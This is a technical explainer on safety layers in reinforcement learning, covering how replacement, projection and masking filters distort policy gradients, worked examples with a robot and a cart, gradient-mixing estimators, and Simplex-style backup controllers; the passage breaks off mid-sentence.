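# Discontinuous safety layers and gradient-based training of policies

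## What a safety layer does and how a policy is trained through it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy reads the state of a system (for a robot, its position and speed) and picks an action. The system moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase later rewards. This process does not prevent a half-trained policy from driving a robot into a wall. A safety layer is a rule between the policy and the system that turns any proposed action into a safe one. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used the name for a final step added to the end of a policy network; other papers call such a rule a safety filter, safeguard or shield.

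The layer protects the system but also alters the signal from which the policy learns. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of proposing action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ denotes the adjustable weights of a neural network; a deterministic policy outputs one action. The return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ is the sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (usually just below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$. The layer $g$ maps the proposed action $a$ to the executed action $\tilde a = g(s, a)$.

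### A robot near a wall

One example is a robot that carries a load along a straight aisle. Its action is a speed command between −2 and 2 metres per second, renewed every tenth of a second. It is 0.6 metres from a wall ahead and, when loaded, can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If we ignore the time it needs to speed up, at 1 metre per second it covers 0.1 metres before the next command and then needs 0.5 metres to stop, which is exactly the distance left. At 2 metres per second it covers 0.2 metres and then needs 2 metres to stop, but only 0.4 remain. It has not hit the wall by the next command, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A shelf 0.6 metres behind the robot sets the same limit in reverse, so the safe commands in this state run from −1 to 1.

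That interval is the safe action set, $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, which contains the actions after which the system can still stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as safe if some policy can satisfy every constraint from the next step onward. The definition looks ahead because a state can violate no constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for filtering the actions of humanoid robots, notes that momentum and limited motors can put a robot in such a state.

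Computing the exact set of safe actions is often too hard, so engineers use a subset of it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a verification procedure that may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. If every accepted action leads only to states in which the procedure accepts at least one further action, safety at every step follows by induction. The guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do. Zhang and colleagues instead learn their safety estimate from data, and they state that it is not a formal certificate.

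### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing layers by what they do to the action. *Replacement* keeps a safe proposal and swaps an unsafe one for a backup action $\psi(s)$:

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The replacement action usually comes from a backup controller, designed by hand and verified beforehand. Here the controller commands a stop, $\psi(s) = 0$. Some layers instead draw the replacement at random from the safe set.

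*Projection* moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 .$$

For the robot, this means clipping the command to the range [−1, 1]. In general, it requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step, though Dalal and colleagues found a closed formula for the case where at most one constraint binds. If the wall is the only constraint, their formula reduces to $\tilde a = a - \max(a - 1,\, 0)$.

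*Masking* keeps unsafe actions out of the choice altogether. With a discrete menu the layer sets the probability of each unsafe item to zero and rescales the rest. If the robot could only pick −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and gave each a probability of one fifth, the mask would strike out the two extremes and leave one third for each of the others. With continuous actions there is no list to strike from, so Krasowski and colleagues stretch or shrink the whole action range to fit the safe set. For the robot:

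$$\tilde a = \frac{a + 2}{4} \cdot 2 - 1 = \frac{a}{2}.$$

Their version needs both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form, the ray mask, which moves each action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. The drawback is that the layer also alters safe proposals. For example, it reduces a robot's proposed speed of 1 metre per second to 0.5, even though 1 is allowed.

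The plot of executed speed (vertical) against proposed speed (horizontal), in metres per second, shows how the three differ. Only the positive half is drawn, and the negative half mirrors it.

```
      replacement           projection            masking
1.00 |        *            |        * * * * *    |                *
0.75 |      *              |      *              |            *
0.50 |    *                |    *                |        *
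0.25 |  *                  |  *                  |    *
0.00 |*         * * * *    |*                    |*
     +-----------------    +-----------------    +-----------------
      0       1       2     0       1       2     0       1       2
```

### Why the layer stays on during training

An engineer could train the policy without a safety layer and add one before deployment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the simple option, with the drawback that the policy may never learn to act safely by itself.

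The option hardly exists on real hardware. Dalal and colleagues had in mind data-centre cooling plants and robot joints, where limits must hold from the start of learning. They argue that a penalty in the reward cannot ensure this, because the policy must violate the limits many times before the penalty changes its behaviour.

Unsafe actions do no damage in simulation, so the reason to train with the layer there is to avoid a mismatch between training and deployment. Walter and colleagues warn that a policy trained without the layer may come to depend on unsafe states or actions. Suppose the robot has learned that the aisle is its quickest route because it can take it at 2 metres per second. Once a layer limits it to 1, a detour might be quicker, but the policy has no experience of the detour. Projection does not help the policy find it because, as Zhang and colleagues note, projection minimises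 the change to the current action and ignores long-run return. Training with the layer on lets the policy adapt to the limit. They also show that with a perfect filter, the best policy under the filter achieves as high a return as the best policy that is safe without one. Their own filter is learned and therefore imperfect, so policies trained with it may fall short of this result.

According to the textbook, a drawback of training a policy behind a filter is that the policy may come to rely on the filter and keep proposing unsafe actions, because the filter always catches them.

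### Jumps, kinks and flat stretches

The graphs above contain three different defects, which harm the learning signal in different ways. Discussions of safety layers tend to call all such problems "discontinuity".

A jump is a discontinuity in the strict sense. Under replacement, the robot runs at full permitted speed if the policy proposes 1.00 metres per second and stops if it proposes 1.01. A kink is milder because the executed action changes continuously and only its slope changes abruptly. Projection has a kink at 1 metre per second, where the slope drops from 1 to 0. Dalal and colleagues compare their layer to the ReLU, the standard building block of neural networks, which has the same kind of kink and causes no trouble in training.

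The flat stretch beyond the kink causes the harm under projection. Proposals of 1.1 and 1.9 both run the robot at 1 metre per second, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from any amount of outcome data which proposal is closer to being right. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Replacement by a fixed backup also has a flat stretch, beyond its jump.

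With more than one action dimension, projection flattens only some directions. Suppose the robot also steers, and the limit concerns speed alone. A proposal of speed 1.8 and steering angle 0.3 becomes speed 1 and steering angle 0.3: the information about speed is gone and the information about steering survives. The Jacobian of the layer, the matrix that says how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal, records this precisely:

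$$\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the corner is the rank loss that makes projection hard to train through.

| Layer | Jump | Kink | Flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fixed backup | at the edge of the safe set | no separate one | all unsafe proposals |
| Projection onto a convex safe set | none | at the edge of the safe set | unsafe proposals, along the direction of the correction |
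| Continuous masking (rescaling) | none in the robot's case | only where the safe set has corners | none |

The second row depends on the safe set being convex. If the set had two separate pieces, a small change in a proposed action near the midpoint between them could switch the nearest safe action from one piece to the other, and the projection would jump. Discrete masking does not fit the table because it has no separate proposed and executed actions to compare. Its discontinuities occur when a change in state adds an action to the set of allowed actions or removes one.

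*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both replacement and projection as binary intervention and uses one switching formula for them. The formula is exact for replacement, but it obscures how projection differs near the boundary, where the nearest safe action is very close to a barely unsafe proposal.

### Two ways to compute the gradient

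How much a defect hurts depends on how the learning algorithm obtains $\nabla_\theta J$. The pathwise gradient applies the chain rule from the return back to the weights, and the layer lies on the way:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q(s,\tilde a)}{\partial \tilde a}\;\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}\;\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

$Q(s, \tilde a)$ is the expected return after executing $\tilde a$ in state $s$, and the middle factor is the layer's Jacobian. Where the Jacobian is zero, the product is zero, no matter how much a different action would increase the return.

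The score-function gradient never differentiates the layer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

$\Psi$ measures how well things went after the proposal, for example by the return. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the formula in two steps. First, an expected value is an integral of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the derivative applies only to them. Second, the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns the result back into an average that can be estimated from samples. The formula uses only the numerical values of the outcomes, so it holds regardless of what the layer did to produce them. Subtracting a constant baseline from $\Psi$ leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

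As an example, the robot makes a single decision with reward $-(\tilde a - 0.6)^2$, so the ideal speed is 0.6 metres per second, and a deterministic policy proposes 1.4. Projection executes 1. The reward would rise if the robot slowed down (the first factor is −0.8), but the Jacobian is 0, so the policy receives no gradient. Replacement executes 0, and the Jacobian is again 0. Masking executes 0.7, and the chain rule gives −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. This is half the reward's gradient at the executed speed, but it correctly moves the policy towards a lower speed.

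Suppose the policy behind the projection layer draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Every draw above 1 earns −0.16, so with −0.16 as the baseline, these draws contribute nothing to the update. A draw of 0.9 earns −0.09, which is 0.07 better than the baseline, so the score-function formula lowers the mean. The noise therefore lets the policy leave the flat stretch. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect for physical systems in general. The effect is weak here because only 2.3 per cent of draws fall below 1, and if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, only about 3 in 100,000 do.

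The pathwise gradient benefits from the same noise, since the safety layer has a Jacobian of 1 at draws inside the safe set. When the layer is a projection, the pathwise and score-function gradients agree on average, despite the projection's kinks. Suh and colleagues prove that the pathwise gradient is correct on average as long as the costs are smooth and the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning roughly that they have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. A jump breaks this condition and biases the pathwise gradient, while the score-function gradient stays unbiased. However, the score-function gradient is noisier and often needs many more samples, though Suh and colleagues note that this is not always so.

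The literature uses a confusing number of names here. Score-function gradients also go by zeroth-order, likelihood-ratio or REINFORCE; pathwise gradients by first-order or reparametrisation.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) belong to the score-function family. Both train a critic, a learned function that predicts returns, but their critic takes only the state as input and is used to compute $\Psi$. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and its successor TD3 train a critic that also takes the action as input, and differentiate it to find which way to change the action. SAC (soft actor-critic) does the same with a random policy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that the critic is a neural network, so its derivative is already available, and that using it gives a less noisy estimate than the likelihood ratio.

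Short-horizon actor-critic also differentiates the physics. Because derivatives through long trajectories tend to explode or vanish, it runs a differentiable simulator for a fixed number of steps, backpropagates the reward through them, and uses a critic to estimate the return from later steps. The derivatives that train the policy all pass through the safety layer's Jacobian.

Two of the papers above draw these distinctions differently. Walter and colleagues group SAC with PPO and REINFORCE as zeroth-order methods. This is fair in that SAC never differentiates the environment, but its policy update is a pathwise gradient through the critic. Cao and colleagues write one chain-rule formula for the whole actor-critic family, including PPO, and conclude that a non-differentiable filter blocks the gradient to the policy. That conclusion holds for DDPG with the layer inside the policy, but not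 for PPO, which weights log-probabilities of proposals and so has no gradient path through the filter.

### Inside the policy or inside the environment

A safety layer can be treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment during training, and its effect on the robot is the same either way. Markgraf and colleagues describe both arrangements.

When the safety layer is part of the environment, the policy outputs a proposed action, and everything after that is treated as part of an unknown system. Zhang and colleagues define this modified system with next state $f(s, g(s,a))$ and reward $r(s, g(s,a))$. They train the policy on it with PPO, using the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns from the filtered system. This requires no change to PPO and no derivative of the layer, but the layer's effects have to be learned from data alone.

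When the safety layer is part of the policy, the policy outputs the executed action. The critic then takes only safe actions as input, and a pathwise algorithm backpropagates through the layer, so the gradient directly reflects how the executed action depends on the proposed one. This requires a differentiable layer and extra computation at every update.

When the policy is random, the projection layer changes the distribution of its actions. The robot's bell curve around 1.4 metres per second becomes a distribution that puts 97.7 per cent of its probability on exactly 1 metre per second. This distribution has no ordinary density at that speed, so the score-function formula can't use the logarithm of the density there. Markgraf and colleagues adopt an earlier result showing that the gradient is still unbiased if the formula uses the log-probability of the action the policy originally proposed.

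Markgraf and colleagues prove that an A2C-type learner, whose critic values states rather than actions, makes identical updates at every iteration whether the safety layer is placed inside the policy or outside it. They also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases for any algorithm. But for DDPG-style deterministic policies the updates differ, and training can produce different final policies. If the layer is inside the policy, the flat stretch appears in the layer's Jacobian. If it is outside, the flat stretch appears in the critic, which learns equal values for all aliased proposals, meaning those the layer maps to the same action.

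Advice conflicts on whether the learner should record the proposed action or the executed one, and the layer's placement also settles this. For a layer inside the policy, the textbook is right to recommend training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that never happened. This problem doesn't arise for a layer inside the environment, because in the filtered system a proposal of 1.4 does lead to driving at 1. Krasowski and colleagues tie the choice to the algorithm. On-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience of the current policy, should fare better with the proposed action, because the executed one did not come from that policy. Off-policy methods such as SAC, which reuse old experience from any source, can use the executed one.

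In actor-critic methods, recording proposals can lead the critic to overvalue unsafe ones, because the filter corrects them before they are executed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes this risk, and its method therefore learns from the executed actions. The two placements can also be combined. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds to PPO a loss whose gradient runs through the filter, to bring the policy's proposals closer to the actions the filter allows.

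## How a single jump gives a policy the wrong gradient

The replacement layer is the one that jumps, and a single decision shows how the jump affects the gradient. This example uses made-up numbers and the same robot in its aisle, but without the shelf behind it. The reward is the robot's executed speed. The policy has one weight, θ, and proposes $a = \theta + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The layer executes $a$ if it is at most 1. Otherwise it stops the robot, so the executed action and the reward are both 0.

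### The term that goes missing

With $p$ for the density of the noise, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \int_{-\infty}^{1-\theta} (\theta + w)\, p(w)\, dw .$$

The weight θ appears twice, once inside the integral and once in its upper limit. Differentiating gives one term for each:

$$J'(\theta) = P(a \le 1) \; - \; p(1-\theta).$$

The first term is the gain from speeding up, because every proposal that passes the layer gets slightly faster. The second is the loss at the edge, where a small increase in θ pushes a few more proposals past 1 and each loses its whole reward of 1. At θ = 0.9 the gain is 0.69 and the loss is 1.76, so the true gradient is −1.07 and the robot should slow down.

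The pathwise gradient differentiates the reward of each draw and then averages. A draw below 1 has slope 1, a draw above 1 has slope 0, and the chance of a draw landing exactly on the edge is zero. The average is therefore 0.69, which is the first term alone and has the wrong sign. More samples do not correct the sign, because the estimate converges to 0.69.

| θ | Average reward | True gradient | Pathwise gradient |
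|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | −1.07 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.42 | −1.49 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | 0.14 | −1.05 | 0.16 |
| 1.40 | 0.02 | −0.25 | 0.02 |

The true and pathwise gradients nearly agree well below the edge. They begin to differ noticeably where the noise starts to reach the jump, which is also where the optimum lies. If θ starts at 0.9 and the step size is 0.01, following the true gradient brings θ to within 0.01 of the optimum, 0.75, in about 40 updates. The pathwise gradient is positive everywhere, so following it increases θ, which reaches 1.4 after about 450 updates. At that value the layer stops the robot almost every time, and the gradient is so small that θ barely changes with further updates.

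Passing the reward's derivative through the layer as if the layer were absent would be no better here, because it gives +1 at every θ.

Suh and colleagues made this problem familiar in robotics with an even simpler example, which they credit to two papers from 2021. It uses the Heaviside function, which is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards. Averaging it over noise gives a smooth S-curve with a positive slope everywhere, but the derivative at every sample is 0, so the pathwise estimate and its variance are both 0. The missing term was known earlier. In *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) write the correct gradient as the usual pathwise average plus a boundary term, which is an integral over the surfaces where the function jumps. In the robot's case, that integral reduces to a single number, −1.76.

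The missing boundary term is easy to add back in one dimension. In many dimensions, it is a surface integral that is hard to estimate, and Lee and colleagues have an efficient method only for simple boundaries, chiefly flat ones. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) points to this limitation and smooths the jump instead.

### Why the score-function gradient gets it right

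The score-function gradient for the same robot is

$$J'(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(a)\, \frac{a-\theta}{\sigma^2} \right],$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward after the layer has acted and σ is 0.2. The estimate compares the rewards of draws on both sides of the edge, and the drop from 1 to 0 shows up in the comparison. The average is −1.07 at θ = 0.9, exactly the true gradient.

Suh and colleagues need the Lipschitz condition for the pathwise gradient but not for the score-function gradient. Their lemma for the score-function gradient assumes only Gaussian noise, a continuously differentiable policy, and dynamics and costs that grow no faster than a polynomial.

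That lemma concerns a policy that acts on the system directly. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, prove the corresponding result for a policy whose actions first pass through a safety filter. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the initial state, each proposed action, each executed action given the proposal, and each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the proposal probabilities depend on θ, so differentiating removes every other term and leaves the ordinary policy gradient, computed with the proposed actions and the rewards that the filtered system returned.

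The proof requires that the filter not depend on θ, but some of the filters that Wang and colleagues consider can violate this condition. These filters assess an action using the probability that the system stays safe if the current controller keeps running. If that controller is the policy in training, each update also changes the filter, and the formula leaves out a term. Wang and colleagues address this by computing the safety probability for a fixed controller or for the safest controller available.

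They also trained a policy behind a hard switch. The system has eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and three actions (down, stay, up), with random disturbances. The reward rises with the state number, but states above 5 count as unsafe, and there the filter overrides the policy and commands "down". Over 1,500 iterations of ten episodes each, the policy learned to collect reward while the filter kept the state in the safe region. Because the policy has only one weight and three actions, this experiment checks that the formula works but doesn't provide evidence about robots.

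### The price in variance

At θ = 0.9, a single pathwise sample has a standard deviation of 0.46 and a single score-function sample has one of 1.9, so the score-function estimator needs about 17 times as many samples for the same precision. Despite its lower variance, the pathwise estimator gives the wrong gradient in this example. The score-function estimator needs only 100 samples to estimate the correct gradient of −1.07 with a standard error of 0.19.

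Real tasks have more steps and more action dimensions. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the score-function gradient by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{H n}{N \sigma^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of time steps, $n$ the number of action dimensions and $N$ the number of samples. The steepness of the dynamics does not appear in the bound, which is the attraction near a jump. The noise does, and it pulls in two directions. Noise is what smooths the jump: $J(\theta)$ has a slope at every θ even though the layer's output does not. Less noise means less smoothing and a noisier gradient, but it also lets the robot drive closer to the limit. At a standard deviation of 0.2 the best θ is 0.75 and earns 0.63 on average. At 0.1 the best θ is 0.83 and earns 0.78, while the variance bound is four times as high. Without noise the best speed is exactly 1, and there is no usable gradient at the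 edge at all.

A baseline does not always help near a jump. Suh and colleagues use the reward of the noise-free proposal as the baseline. In the robot's case that reward is 0.9, and subtracting it raises the standard deviation from 1.9 to 3.2, because the draws that the layer replaces now contribute large negative numbers. Subtracting the average reward, 0.55, instead lowers the standard deviation to 1.7.

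Knowing how the layer works can help reduce the noise in the gradient estimate further. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, study systems that clip actions to an interval. All proposals beyond a given bound produce the same action, so the differences between their scores only add noise. Their estimator replaces each of these scores with their average, which is the gradient of the log-probability that a proposal falls beyond that bound. They prove that this estimator is unbiased and has lower variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a wider class of policies, with a stronger guarantee on the variance. The same averaging works for the robot, since every proposal above 1 ends in a stop. It reduces the standard deviation from 1.7 to 1.5, which is useful but leaves most of the noise.

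### A steep ramp instead of a jump

An engineer could make the layer continuous by replacing the jump with a linear ramp, so that the executed speed falls from 1 to 0 as the proposed speed rises from 1 to 1.001. The layer is then Lipschitz, so the pathwise gradient is unbiased.

The pathwise gradient is hardly more useful with the ramp than with the jump. At θ = 0.9, a draw lands on the ramp with probability 0.0018. About 84 per cent of batches of 100 draws miss the ramp and give an estimate near +0.69, just as with the jump. In the other 16 per cent, at least one draw lands on the ramp, where the slope is −1,000, and the estimate drops to about −9 or lower. The average over all batches is the correct value, −1.07, but no single batch gives an estimate close to it. The pathwise gradient would need about 48,000 samples to match the precision of the score-function gradient with 100.

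Many implementations make this worse by capping the size of each update. If the cap is 1, the rare large estimates count as −1 and the frequent wrong ones still count as +0.69, so the average step is about +0.4, which again has the wrong sign.

Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. A gradient has it if, with high probability, the samples cluster tightly around a value far from the true mean. Their simplest case is a quantity that equals $1/\beta$ with a small probability β and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, yet nearly every sample is 0. The effect is hard to detect because the samples usually don't show the high variance that would warn of a problem. On the ramp, the true variance of a single pathwise sample is about 1,760, but a batch that has missed the ramp has a sample variance of about 0.21.

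Simulators of physical contact have many such ramps. In the standard Coulomb model, friction switches abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses. Simulators often replace this switch with a steep line, and a steeper line makes the friction more realistic but the gradient worse. Similarly, making a safety layer formally continuous is not enough. The transition must also be wide enough for the noise level and batch size. About one draw in six would land on a ramp 0.1 wide, and ordinary averaging could handle that. Safety layers that blend the policy's action with the backup's widen the ramp deliberately.

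### Mixing the two gradients

Since the pathwise gradient is good far from a jump and the score-function gradient is good near one, it is natural to combine them. The α-order estimator of Suh and colleagues is a weighted average,

$$\hat g_\alpha = \alpha\, \hat g_{1} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat g_{0},$$

with $\hat g_1$ the pathwise and $\hat g_0$ the score-function estimate. The older way of choosing α is inverse-variance weighting, which trusts each estimate in proportion to its precision:

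$$\alpha = \frac{\hat\sigma_0^2}{\hat\sigma_0^2 + \hat\sigma_1^2}.$$

The rule fails badly for the robot at θ = 0.9. The measured variances are 3.67 and 0.21, so α is 0.945 and the mixture is +0.59. The pathwise gradient has the lower variance because it misses the jump, so the rule gives it most of the weight.

Suh and colleagues therefore also require $\varepsilon + \alpha B \le \gamma$, where $B$ is the distance between the two estimates, ε is a confidence bound on the error of the score-function estimate, and γ is the largest acceptable error. If the inverse-variance weight breaks this limit, they reduce α to $(\gamma-\varepsilon)/B$, or to 0 if ε alone exceeds γ. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the robot's α falls to 0.06 and the mixture is −0.97, close to the true value.

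Suh and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated contact. In one task, the optimiser chooses the angle at which to throw a ball over a wall. The pathwise gradient got stuck in a flat region, while the score-function gradient and the mixture both found the optimum. In another, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The pathwise gradient pushed the aim past the edge of the bar and never recovered. A tennis-like task trained a controller with 21 weights over 200 time steps, and the pathwise policy went on missing many of the balls. The mixture was at most slightly faster than the score-function gradient alone, and its main advantage was that it avoided the pathwise gradient's failures. They also conclude from these tasks that a biased gradient can change which solution training reaches as well as how fast it learns, which agrees with the robot's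 run to 1.4.

### The 2026 re-examination

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) revisited these experiments to ask whether the check works without careful tuning and whether bias is the main obstacle.

They object that the check relies on the score-function estimate, the noisier of the two. With few samples, ε is large, α drops to 0, and the method discards a pathwise gradient that may be good. The tolerance γ also has no natural scale. In their experiments, it had to range from 0.005 on one task to $10^8$ on another.

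Their replacement, DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient), looks at the rewards themselves. If a function is smooth, large swings in its value must come with large swings in its slope. The test compares the two:

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\lVert \overline{\nabla f} \rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the measured variance of the pathwise gradient, with an allowance $\varepsilon_v$ for sampling error. The right-hand side estimates how large that variance would be if the reward $f$ were roughly quadratic, given how much $f$ varies and how steep it is on average. The constant $c$ sets how far from quadratic $f$ may be. DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting if the inequality holds and the score-function gradient alone otherwise.

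The robot example illustrates the test. At θ = 0.9 the left side is 0.21 plus a small allowance. The reward has a variance of 0.149, so with $c$ = 0.3 the right side is 4.3. The slopes vary far too little to explain the variance in the reward, so the test correctly fails. At θ = 0.5 the right side is −0.6, so the test passes and the method can use the pathwise gradient, which is nearly correct there.

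Onoda and colleagues kept $c$ at 0.3 on the contact tasks, and performance barely changed for any value between 0.1 and 0.9. DDCG did as well as the tuned α-order estimator or better. The difference was clearest with small batches. With ten samples on the ball-and-wall task, the older method used only the score-function gradient, while DDCG still distinguished smooth regions from rough ones. On tennis the two reached the same final performance, though over only four random seeds. A calculation for a linear reward suggests why the new test works well with small batches. For the same relative precision, the older check needs about $(d+1)/2$ times as many samples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and a simulation with 128 dimensions gave a factor of 65.5. This compares only the two test statistics and does not directly measure how fast a policy learns.

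When two simulated blocks collided stiffly, both methods produced weights close to plain inverse-variance weighting and still optimised the task. This indicates that the stiffness caused variance in the pathwise gradients, not the bias that had been expected.

The second half of the study follows up on this with three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Onoda and colleagues made the contacts ten times as stiff as usual for the ant and fifty times for the hopper, to make any bias more likely to appear. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, does not test for jumps. It applies inverse-variance weighting separately at each time step and for each action dimension. It needs no extra simulator calls because it measures the variances across simulations that already run in parallel.

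On the ant, IVW-H earned the highest return, ahead of ordinary inverse-variance weighting and of GIPPO, an earlier method that feeds simulator gradients into PPO. The pure score-function and pathwise gradients both struggled. On the hopper, IVW-H again came first, the score-function gradient beat the pathwise one, and GIPPO failed to learn. On CartPole, all methods except the pure score-function gradient did about equally well. The α-order estimator never beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on the ant or the hopper, with γ anywhere from 10 to $10^6$. Onoda and colleagues argue that if bias were the bottleneck, some value of γ should have removed it and made the α-order estimator better. They conclude that controlling variance carefully often matters more in practice than detecting discontinuities.

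The argument is reasonable, but the α-order estimator's failure to help is weak evidence that there was nothing to detect, because they had just shown that this detector is unreliable with noisy gradients. DDCG would have been a better test, but they did not run it on the ant or the hopper.

### From physical contact to safety layers

Both studies deal with bodies that touch, slip or miss each other, and neither includes a safety layer. Walter and colleagues, who do study safety layers, also attribute empirical bias to complex or contact-rich environments. The lemmas still apply to safety layers because the mathematics is the same whatever causes the jump, but applying the practical findings requires more care.

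The 2026 conclusion about variance applies least well to replacement. In the ant and hopper tasks, contact has a finite stiffness, so it produces large pathwise gradients that inverse-variance weighting can respond to. A replacement layer is a strict jump that produces no large gradients, and the same weighting gives 94.5 per cent of the weight to the wrong gradient. The conclusion is more plausible for projection onto a convex safe set, which bends but does not jump and so does not introduce this bias.

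Safety layers also often put the jump near the best policy, because the reward favors actions close to the safety limit. If the reward increases with speed, for example, the fastest safe speed is right next to the unsafe ones. The robot's best θ is only 1.3 standard deviations from the limit. A good throw, by contrast, may stay well clear of the angles at which the ball meets the edge of the wall.

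The size of the bias depends on the backup. In general, the missing term is the density of proposals at the edge multiplied by the drop in return there. In the example, the drop is the whole reward. If the backup slowed the robot for a tenth of a second and then handed back control, the return over a long journey might barely drop, and the bias would be small. The drop would be large if the backup stopped the robot and kept it there.

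Discontinuities are easier to detect in a safety layer than in contact, because the layer is a written rule that can record every intervention. If it replaced some proposals in a batch and passed others, the batch straddled the edge, and the record shows this without a statistical test. But if it replaced every proposal, as happens in 79 per cent of batches of ten at θ = 1.4, every reward and every slope is 0. Both gradient estimates are then 0, so DDCG's inequality holds trivially as 0 ≥ 0, and no way of mixing the estimates can recover the missing information.

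The bias affects only methods that differentiate through the safety layer, but such methods are in use. One is short-horizon actor-critic, which, according to Walter and colleagues, counters empirical bias with a smooth critic. The smooth critic does not remove the bias that a jump in the layer causes within the short simulated stretch.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the filter itself. The method simulates the filtered system from a few sampled initial states and differentiates the average cost with respect to the filter's parameters. The result of Wang and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires a filter that does not depend on the parameters being trained. If such a filter jumped between one initial state and the next, averaging over initial states would lose the boundary term, just as averaging over noise does for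 the robot.

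## Switching to a backup controller, and blending with it instead

A wheeled robot can use stopping as its backup, but a quadrotor in the air or a pole balanced on a cart needs a backup controller that keeps acting. The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to pair such a backup with an unverified controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely on running systems. A monitor lets the unverified controller act as long as the backup could still recover the system, and otherwise switches to the backup. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the unverified controller once the system is safe and stable again.

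In reinforcement learning the policy is the unverified controller, and Simplex is a replacement layer. Cao and colleagues used Simplex as the main baseline for AutoSafe, their method for blending the two controllers instead of switching between them.

### Margin, threshold and switch

A cart on a rail, with made-up numbers, illustrates the design. The cart must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre and below 1 metre per second, and its motor can accelerate it by at most 3 metres per second squared. The backup is a linear feedback controller that acts like a spring and a damper. At position $x$ and velocity $v$, it commands an acceleration of $a = -4x - 2v$.

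The next ingredient is a function that never increases while the backup is in control, known as a Lyapunov function. Here $V = 4x^2 + v^2$ works, because under the backup its rate of change is $-4v^2$. A cart that starts with $V \le 1$ therefore keeps $V \le 1$ for as long as the backup runs. The states with $V \le 1$ form an ellipse that lies inside both limits, and within it the backup never asks for more than 2.83 metres per second squared. The safety margin is the distance left in these terms:

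$$\Delta(s) = 1 - s^\top P s ,$$

where $s$ is the state and $s^\top P s$ is the general way of writing a quadratic function such as $V$. The margin is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge of the ellipse.

For larger systems, Cao and colleagues compute the matrix $P$ and the feedback gains $F$ together. They solve an optimisation problem that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while $V$ shrinks under the backup and the state and motor limits hold. They solve it once, before training, so at run time the monitor only has to multiply a few matrices. The layer is then

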